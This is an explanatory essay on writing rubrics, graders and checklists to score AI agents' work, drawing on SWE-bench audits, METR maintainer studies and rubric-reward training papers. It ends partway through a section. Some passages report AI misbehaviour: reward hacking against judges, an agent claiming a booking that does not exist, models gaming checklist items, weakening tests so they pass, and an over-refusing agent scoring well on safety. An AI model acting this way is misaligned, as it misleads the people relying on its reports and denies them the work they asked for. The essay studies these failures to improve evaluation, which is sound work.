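# Specifying subjective task goals for AI agents with multi-dimensional evaluation

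## How an AI agent is given a goal and told how well it did

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task for a person over many steps and produces a result, such as a repaired program, a flight booking or a written report. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text. The model can write commands to run tools, which are programs such as a search engine, a file editor or a calculator. Surrounding software runs each command and returns the output, the model uses that output to choose its next command, and the cycle repeats. Willison (2025) noted down a short version of this definition at a workshop held by Anthropic, which develops Claude: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

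Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides systems that use a language model and tools into workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand and the model only fills them in, and agents, which choose the steps themselves. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Since the person assigning such a task cannot prescribe the steps, the instructions have to describe the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not think of.

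Suppose a town council gives an AI agent this request: "Write a report for the council on whether to replace our 40 diesel buses with electric ones." The agent can search for prices, open any files the council has supplied, run calculations and write a draft. But the request contains only a task and a subject, with no criteria for judging the report. If two agents each returned a report, the council couldn't tell from the request alone which was better, or whether either was good enough.

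### What a usable goal contains

A goal that an agent can work towards and that someone can check afterwards has five parts: a request, criteria that describe good work, a judge that compares the work with those criteria, an aggregation rule that combines the judge's findings into one score or verdict, and a way to act on that result.

All five appear in a commercial product. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of instructions for developers, explains how to give an agent a target and let it revise its work until it meets the target. The example is a one-line request for a spreadsheet with a discounted cash flow model of the retailer Costco. (Such a model estimates what a company is worth from the cash it is expected to earn.) The developer must also supply a written list of criteria. The sample list has twelve criteria under five headings, such as "Revenue Projections" and "Discount Rate".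 One criterion requires revenue figures from the last five financial years, and another requires the key assumptions to be on a separate sheet.

A second language model, which Anthropic calls a grader, judges the work. Anthropic gives it a separate context window (the text a model works from) so that the agent's choices don't influence the verdict. The grader checks each criterion independently and returns an overall result with an explanation. In the sample result, the spreadsheet passes with all twelve criteria met. If the work falls short, the agent receives the explanation and starts another round.

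The council's request has only the first of these parts. Somebody still has to write the other four, which is most of the difficulty.

### The vocabulary of scoring

The simplest goals need only a *binary success criterion*, a single test of the whole result that returns either pass or fail. If a person asks an agent to book a flight, the test can be whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic uses this example to distinguish what an agent reports from what it has achieved, since an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no booking.

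Some work can be good in one respect and poor in another. A *dimension* is a broad aspect of quality that a judge scores separately, such as accuracy or clarity. Descript makes an agent that edits videos, and according to Anthropic, its developers built their tests around three dimensions: the agent should not break things, should do what the user asked, and should do it well. An edit could follow the user's instruction exactly and still look clumsy. A judge's separate scores would make that clear, but a single overall score would not.

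A *criterion* is one specific requirement that a judge can check, and it usually belongs to a dimension. Anthropic contrasts "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" (a CSV is a plain table file) with "The data looks good". Anyone who opens the file can confirm the first, but the second leaves the judge to make up a standard, so the verdict will change from one reading to the next. In its advice on evaluation, Anthropic suggests testing a criterion by asking whether two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

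A *rubric* is the written set of dimensions and criteria, together with their weights and the instructions for scoring. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. The twelve requirements for the Costco spreadsheet form a small rubric. Its five headings group the criteria by part of the spreadsheet, but they are not strictly dimensions, because Anthropic doesn't describe a separate score for each heading. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a rubric to state its criteria in plain language, organise them through explicit relationships, divide them into mutually independent units, and allow others to repeat the check.

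The same survey distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores each dimension, often on a graded scale. An atomic rubric divides quality further, into small statements that are either true or false of the work. Many rubrics for language models are atomic, but researchers disagree on what the word "rubric" refers to. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, has a language model mark each report pass or fail on each of its weighted requirements, and calls each requirement a "rubric". Chen and colleagues use the word for the whole list of requirements, as does *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics.

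The *judge* is the person or language model that applies the rubric to a piece of work, such as a transport planner who marks the council's report or the grader that checks the Costco spreadsheet. *RubricHub* separates criteria that a simple program can verify, such as a word count, from those that need a language model, such as tone or depth of reasoning. According to Anthropic, programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Language models can handle open-ended work, but they can give different verdicts on the same piece and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore recommends programs where possible, language models where necessary, and people for additional validation.

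*Aggregation* is the rule that turns the judge's separate scores into one score or verdict. A developer can add up weighted scores, require every check to pass, or mix the two. This choice determines whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

### Feedback during the job, reward in training

The scores can be used in two quite different ways. One is to guide the agent while it works on a particular request, either as feedback or to decide when it stops. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows developers how to build such a loop for a research brief with citations. One agent writes a draft. A grader then opens every web address the draft cites, checks every quotation, and compares the brief with a rubric. The writer uses the grader's findings to revise the brief until it passes.

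A loop like this needs a stopping point in case the brief never passes. Anthropic's loop ends when the grader finds that the work satisfies the rubric, or when the agent has used all its rounds. The default is three rounds, and the developer can set a different number, up to 20. The loop also ends if the rubric doesn't apply to the work, for example because it contradicts the request. Developers can also use scores without any revision, by having several candidates written and keeping the one with the highest score.

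None of this changes the language model. The feedback is available to it only during the job. If the council returns next month with a question about tram lines, the same model will start without the lessons from this job unless somebody has stored them and supplies them again.

Training changes the billions of adjustable numbers in a language model that determine which words it is likely to produce. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model keeps the habits the rubric rewarded even when the rubric is no longer present, and those habits will appear in its responses to requests that the rubric's writer never had in mind.

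Researchers who train models on rubric scores often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

The scores can come from a binary success criterion. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model on mathematics, programming and logic problems. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer, which the model had to put in a marked place, with the known solution, so nobody had to describe good mathematical reasoning. For programming, it ran the model's code against prepared tests. A second reward covered only the layout of the reply. During training, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition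 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions in medicine and science where a comparison with one correct answer would miss much of what matters. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, another language model scored them with the rubric, and the scores became the rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the older method of checking for one correct answer is a special case of theirs, in which the rubric has a single criterion.

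Benchmarks such as *LifeSearch* also use rubric scores to compare agents, averaging each agent's scores over many tasks. This comparison doesn't affect the current task or the model, and it influences agents only if someone starts to train or select them by the result.

### When the score becomes the target

Pressure matters because a score is only a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. A car dealer who wants profit may pay the sales staff by the number of cars they sell, since more sales usually bring more profit. The staff can then raise the number by selling cars at a loss. This is *gaming*, which means raising the proxy while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. An agent whose rubric favours citing many sources can similarly add sources that have little to do with the argument. When gaming arises in training, researchers call it reward hacking.

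The general observation is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The familiar wording came later, from writing about audits and examinations in universities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models and found that as they pushed a proxy score higher, the "true" score first rose and then fell. The true score came from a larger model, which they used in place of human judgement.

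The law applies to both uses of a rubric, but more strongly in training than at run time. At run time, an agent on Anthropic's platform gets at most 20 rounds to find out what earns a high score. The first DeepSeek-R1 model went through 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million scored answers in total. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a weakness in the judge, an agent will probably not find that weakness in 20 rounds, but it would turn up about 500 times in training, and each time the reward would make the model slightly more likely to exploit it again.

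For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used only programs to check answers, because it had observed that learned reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests, which it had no program to check, it used learned models of human preference. It did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that more steps with that reward may lead to hacking. A program can't check the council's report either, because the question of the 40 buses has no answer key. Anyone who scores the report has to rely on a judge that can be wrong.

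## Why one pass-or-fail test cannot define good code or a good report

Software seems like the easiest open-ended field in which to define good work with a pass-or-fail test instead of relying on a fallible judge. Programmers already write automated tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check that it behaves as it should, and DeepSeek used such tests to score its model's code.

There are four reasons to doubt that one pass-or-fail test can define good code or a good report. First, passing the test may be necessary but not enough to make the work good. Second, quality comes in degrees, which a pass or a fail can't show. Third, improving one aspect of quality can damage another. Fourth, what counts as good depends on who will use the work and where. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

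### Code that passes its tests and still isn't wanted

In an open-source project, outsiders propose code changes, called pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the maintainers' standard with automated tests in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR ran the agent's code against tests the agent had not seen, written by the human author of each change. Its staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work.

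The agent passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. None of the 15 pull requests was ready to merge. METR sorted the faults into five types:

| Fault | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
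| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column is only a rough indication because it covers just four passing attempts. Still, the pattern makes sense, since the tests separated working code from broken code fairly well but had little bearing on the other faults. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in two. METR judged the result functionally identical to the human version, but the agent had not used an existing counting function in the project, its code was longer than necessary, and its tests, documentation and formatting all fell short.

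METR's own staff made these judgements. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR instead paid four active maintainers from three projects to review code written for SWE-bench Verified. This widely used benchmark has 500 real problems from Python projects, and an agent passes a problem if its code passes every test. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems, and most of the changes had passed. The changes came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

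Maintainers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 per cent. METR treated that figure as the practical maximum and divided every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34 per cent would score 50. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (35 points without the adjustment).

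The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code itself was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. More thorough tests might catch the functional errors that slip through, but testing whether code works won't reveal that working code is verbose.

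The comparison was hard on the agents because they had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review. It was also lenient, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and it notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better. But whatever the agents were capable of, a maintainer could not conclude from a pass that a change was fit to merge.

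The maintainer's decision to merge is also insufficient as the single test. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that would later need a repair looked almost the same as the rest.

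### Tests that reject correct work

Besides being too generous, a test can be too strict and fail good work.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently examined each problem. They found that 59.4 per cent of the problems had material defects in the tests, the problem description, or both.

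In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not specify. One problem calls for changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of Python's type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. One such problem comes from a human-written change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests check all three, though the description covers only one, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault and then failed.

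The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests would be more common among such problems. If every problem outside the audit were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, would be defective. METR's maintainers found a lower rate when they reviewed a few changes that had failed, with the tests rejecting valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. That sample was small, not random, and drawn from three projects. The two figures are compatible, and both are well above zero for a benchmark that OpenAI had already paid engineers to screen for this defect.

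Passing an over-strict test can also mean that the model has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specifically ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, which let it pass.

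OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the main defect in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI says part of the problem is that the tests were originally written to check one particular change, often after a long discussion among colleagues, and did not need to define every acceptable solution.

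An engineer can fix these defects by deleting the check on the function's name or adding the missing cases. The test will then be a fairer measure of whether the code works, but it still won't show whether anyone would want to maintain that code.

### Research papers that ran every experiment and failed

Reports have no equivalent of a test suite, but many of the steps behind them can be checked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents a task in which those steps went well but the result was poor. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. An agent running Claude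 Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further funds for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete, typeset papers and code to reproduce the results. Most of the colleagues Kirgis and Kapoor surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did not. They would have scored well on a checklist of whether the experiments had run and whether the results could be reproduced.

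The reviewers rejected both papers. These were the marks:

| | Paper on personas | Paper on changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The main objections were to the agents' judgement. They had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and drawn conclusions that the data couldn't support. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect the change, found that none worked, and argued that no such method could. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

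Both papers also ran onto a tenth page. NeurIPS allows nine, so the conference would have rejected them unread. A program could have caught this, so a simple pass-or-fail check was worth having even here, but cutting a page would have satisfied it without improving the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, and saw many of the same failures. A conference paper is an unusually demanding kind of report, but an answer to the council's question about buses can also follow every step correctly and still reach a conclusion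 that a knowledgeable reader wouldn't accept.

### Near misses and the lost information

A maintainer's verdict is the same whether they think a change is worthless or want another 20 minutes of work on it. In its 2025 study, METR estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable. Those that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. The estimates are rough, and they don't always follow the test results. METR thought that one attempt, which failed its tests because it ignored a customised setting, needed 20 minutes of work, while another, whose core functionality it found correct, needed 30.

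The maintainers in the 2026 study also rated progress towards a mergeable change on a scale from 0 to 100. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes but gave them an average score of about 90. So the maintainers largely agreed that the work was good and differed over whether it was good enough to merge. METR attributes this partly to subjectivity in "the last mile". Conference reviewing has the same weakness. NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

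A graded scale can still have a pass mark. METR set one, counting a change as a pass if it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, and the gap between tests and maintainers stayed much the same. But a grade can't be recovered from a pass-or-fail result, and the lost detail may be the useful part. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Yet on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's changes drew only complaints about code quality. The acceptance rate alone would have missed most of this improvement.

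### When improving one part damages another

The council could ask for a report that covers every bus route and every type of battery, or for one that its members can read in an evening, but it would struggle to get both. If the agent's first draft gets only a "fail", the agent can't know whether to add material or cut it.

When AI reviewers questioned whether a finding in the research agents' drafts was sound, the agents mostly narrowed the claim and added caveats. This made the papers more honest but harder to read. The human reviewer of the paper on personas found it "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent's own last review included a complaint about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

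Code shows signs of the same conflict. *SWE-IF* (2025) took existing programming problems and added the kinds of instructions users routinely give about how code should be written. Of the 31 language models tested, even the strongest had trouble following several instructions at once, and their code became less likely to work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) cites an experiment by Santa Molison and colleagues in which further training made the defects in a model's code less severe but made the code somewhat less likely to do its job.

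It is less clear how much the conflict between qualities is inherent in the work. Many of the faults that METR listed in 2025 were omissions. An agent that forgets the documentation hasn't traded it for correct code, and METR notes that each fault might be easy to fix once pointed out. Real trade-offs arise when something is limited, such as the reader's time or the number of instructions a model can follow at once. A binary test is still possible in those cases, because someone can decide in advance how to weigh brevity against detail and fail any report that strikes a worse balance. But that decision would be hidden inside the test, and the agent wouldn't learn whether its report lacked brevity or detail. This is the least well supported of the four objections to a single test.

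### The same work, a different reader

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments in the 2026 study was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some of the variation may reflect different project standards. But METR had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, and two for scikit-learn, so its figures cannot show whether a project has strict standards or just a strict reviewer.

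Larger studies of ordinary practice also find that acceptance varies with the type of work and the project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers merge agents' changes to build scripts and other routine material more readily than new functions, and that the difference shrinks as a project matures. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, which covers changes that tidy code without altering its behaviour, developers merged 73.5 per cent of the agents' proposals. This result is far more favourable to agents than METR's, but the tasks were different and agents in METR's studies could not revise their work after a review, so neither result measures the quality of agents' code in general.

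The projects in METR's 2025 study were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors. METR notes that they need strict documentation and formatting rules that many smaller projects don't have. A script that one person will run once and delete may be good without documentation. Sometimes the instructions also leave the correct behaviour unclear. One task asked for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the human version returned nothing, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which was right.

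This objection rules out a universal test of good code, but not a test specific to one project. Many projects already use programs to reject any change that breaks their house style, and the best reply to the arguments above starts from these programs.

### The case for many small tests

Most of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes could be put as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change uses the project's existing functions or comes with documentation. METR's five types of fault are also five binary items. If taste can be broken down in this way, the problem with the original tests was that there were too few of them. More questions would cover what the original tests missed, the number of yeses would show how good the work was, the pattern of noes would show which side of a trade-off had suffered, and each reader could have their own list.

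*SWE-IF* provides good evidence for this view. It used 30 kinds of instruction, each with a program to check compliance. A score that combined instruction compliance and whether the code worked agreed with human preferences better than either measure alone. Compliance was the main difference between the models. The programs could therefore check, item by item and to a useful extent, the part of quality that people describe as a feeling about the code.

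Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to training. They had a language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests, and they defined a response as acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. A larger model judged pairs of responses against the checklist, with help from small programs where an item could be verified exactly. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better response in each pair, and its results improved on all five benchmarks they tried.

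They also trained a version with the same judge and nearly the same instructions but no checklist, so the judge gave each response a single overall score. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model meets the requirements in a request, the untrained model met 78.1 per cent of them. Training with the overall score lowered this to 76.1, and training with the checklist raised it to 84.1. One example suggests why. The task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one response was correct while another was a jumble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100 out of 100. With a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was complete and accurate, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0.

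The method is less binary than its definition, though. The judge answers each question with a number from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 readings, and the overall score is a weighted average of those numbers. The training score doesn't use the rule that every answer must be yes. There is good reason to avoid that rule, because a response with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements will meet all of them only 36 per cent of the time. The paper's results on FollowBench, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, show the effect. From the first level to the fifth, the share of individual requirements that the untrained model met fell from 87.4 to 79.0 per cent, while the share of responses that met every requirement fell from 87.4 to 54.4 per cent. The all-or-nothing count made the decline look about four times as steep for the same responses, and such a count also gives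 a model in training very little to learn from.

Checklists can also miss things. In early runs, the model began to write high-level overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, because an overview could satisfy the items. Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly, contain no unnecessary material, and use a suitable tone. This is technically a yes-or-no question, but answering it requires reading the whole response and forming an opinion, so it brings back some of the overall judgement that the checklist was meant to replace.

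Three of the five benchmarks test whether a model obeys explicit requirements, which is what a checklist trains. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compare a model's complete answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's. The model trained on checklists improved on these two as well, but a model trained on Skywork, a learned model of which responses people prefer, did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it won 44.8 per cent of comparisons against the checklist model's 36.2. On FollowBench, however, the Skywork-trained model met all the requirements less often than it had before training. Checklists and models of general preference evidently capture different things.

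The objections to a single test don't apply to yes-or-no questions, which are often the most reliable part of an assessment. The problem is reducing all the answers to one verdict, whether a program, a maintainer or a conference committee delivers it. If the council learns that its report covers purchase prices, omits the cost of new charging equipment and takes three hours to read, it can decide what to ask for next, which it couldn't do if it learned only that the report had failed.

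## Turning a vague goal into dimensions that can be scored

The council knows more about what makes a good bus report than it includes in its one-sentence request to an agent. A transport officer would notice at once if a draft left out the cost of chargers or made a recommendation that contradicted its own figures. To write a rubric, the officer has to put that knowledge into words before the report exists. One practical way is to collect good and bad examples, name the dimensions on which they differ, and write criteria under each dimension. The officer can then describe the score levels, mark what is essential, set weights, and test the rubric on work of known quality.

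Four rubric systems from 2025 and 2026 show how much these steps can vary. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, then used the rubric scores as training rewards. HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores replies to people with health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for long research reports of the kind the council wants. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write rubrics for code changes.

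| | Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench | Sharma and colleagues | Raghavendra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20,166 medical and 20,625 scientific questions | 5,000 conversations | 101 research requests | 500 programming problems |
| Criteria per task | About 7.5 | About 10 | About 26 | More than 20 |
| Who wrote them | GPT-4o or o3-mini, from a reference answer | Physicians | People with a strong science or technical background | Claude Sonnet 4.5, after exploring the project's code |
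| Verdict on each criterion | Yes or no | Yes or no | Not, partially or fully satisfied | Yes or no |
| Weights | Four classes of importance | Positive and negative points | −5 to +5 | 1 to 3 |

### Collecting good and bad examples

Most people asked what makes a report good will say something like "accuracy" or "depth", which would fit any report. They can point to specific differences when they compare two finished reports. For example, one report on electric buses might include the cost of a new power connection at the depot, while another compares buses without mentioning where they will charge.

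Language models that write rubrics benefit from examples too. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, the reference answer to each question substitutes for an expert's advice. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The resulting rubric requires, among other things, the formula, the smaller dose, and the reason for not giving the full dose.

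To measure how much the reference answer helps, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The model scored 35.9 per cent when the rubrics were written from reference answers and 32.0 per cent when the model writing the rubrics saw only the question. It scored 23.9 per cent when a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 31.7 per cent when the judge compared each answer directly with the reference answer. Even rubrics written without a reference answer therefore worked much better than an unguided rating, and using the reference answer to write them added about four points.

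In the main experiments, which used the larger sets of medical and scientific questions, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31 per cent over the unguided rating on HealthBench. But GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from learning to write answers that this particular model scores highly. The relative gain was up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be marked without a judge's opinion.

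A rubric based on a single example may turn that example's incidental features into requirements. For instance, a doctor who recommended a different but defensible dose would miss one of the bicarbonate rubric's essential criteria. Several good examples that differ from each other reduce this risk, since the features they share are more likely to matter. Bad examples should be plausible failures. The council would learn little about how to judge a report on buses from a report about trams, because it would be easy to reject.

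### Naming the dimensions

Sharma and colleagues divide the quality of a research report into six dimensions. Two are explicit requirements, which are the points the request asks for, and implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The other four are synthesis across sources, use of references, communication quality, and instruction following, which includes format and tone.

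Raghavendra and colleagues use four dimensions for code. "File change" is whether the edits are small, local and sufficient. "Spec alignment" is whether they do what the problem description requires. "Integrity" covers cheating and bad habits, such as weakening a test so that it passes, and "runtime" covers how the program should behave when it runs.

Separate dimensions are useful if they show where an agent is weak. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of three commercial research agents, implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of all failures, while the agents did well at finding explicit facts and communicating them. A council seeing this pattern would spend its effort spelling out what it expects and checking whether the report connects its findings. In the code study, changes that failed the benchmark's tests often kept a high score for integrity but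 lost marks on the other three dimensions, because the models rarely cheated even when their fixes were inadequate.

It also helps to include dimensions that trade off against each other. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026), a system for training agents to use tools safely, scores the safety of the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them and its final response. An agent that refused every request could do well on all three, so *RUBAS* also scores helpfulness. Similarly, a council that scores coverage should also score clarity, or it will encourage very long reports.

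Many designers want a rubric's criteria not to overlap, because if two criteria cover the same fault, the work loses marks for it twice. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instructs a rubric-writing model to produce criteria that are mutually exclusive and together cover everything that matters. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their agent a similar instruction, but it didn't always work. In their sample rubric for a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, two criteria require essentially the same edit, which sets a variable in one method before a particular call. A change that fixed the bug in another way would fail both.

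The qualities can't be completely separated, because they affect one another. If the bus report gives the wrong price for a battery, its figures are inaccurate and its cost comparison is unreliable. The council can still decide where to count the error, for example by using accuracy to score whether the figures match their sources and reasoning to score whether the conclusion would follow if the figures were right.

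### Writing criteria that a judge can check

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that each criterion cover only one aspect. For example, "identifies George Washington as the first president and mentions that he served two terms" should be split into two criteria, because otherwise the judge has no correct verdict for an answer that gets only one of them right. The paper also recommends that a criterion include whatever the judge needs to apply it. A judge can apply "mentions the capital city of Canada" only if it knows the capital, so the criterion should be written as "mentions that the capital city of Canada is Ottawa".

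The council can't follow all of this advice. It can't write the correct price of an electric bus into a criterion because it doesn't know the price, and it wants the report partly to find out. It can only describe a check, such as whether each price has a source that gives the same price. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* also advises against criteria that require an outside search, but that rule would exclude the most important check on the accuracy of original research. The judge needs access to the sources, which the grader in Nowicki and Bhat's loop had.

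Criteria can be general enough to apply to any task or written for the task at hand. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of four general criteria, which required a response to have no factual errors, answer all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. Models trained on this list did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each question, because the general criteria did not cover what each question specifically required. General criteria take less work and allow comparison across tasks, but a criterion like "answers all essential parts" leaves the judge to work out what those parts are.

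In the code study, specific criteria came from exploring the project. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the problem description, it wrote criteria such as requiring the change to target the code that handles certain operators. After searching the project's files, it could name the method to add and the class to add it to. Rubrics written without project access were less useful for picking the best of several candidate changes, by 4.0 percentage points for one model's candidates and 1.4 for another's.

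But a criterion that names the method to add can reject a good solution that adds a different one, just as the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code for using the wrong function name. Raghavendra and colleagues examined changes that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7 out of 1 on the rubric. They had GPT-5 assess the rubric-based criticisms, and it judged 54 per cent useful and 46 per cent of low value, often because the rubric required one particular fix. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics.

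One useful objection concerned the Matplotlib bug, which crashed the program when a user saved a chart containing a smaller inset chart. The candidate change prevented the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. It passed the tests but failed the rubric's criterion for the inset's position and size, because the inset no longer got its proper place in the saved image.

The wording of a criterion affects how well a language model applies it. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between model judges and human graders on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a few short bracketed examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to four points. Having a language model rewrite each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with added definitions and examples, lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. The researchers suggest that the longer versions changed the meaning and emphasis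 of the originals.

#### Faults that should be absent

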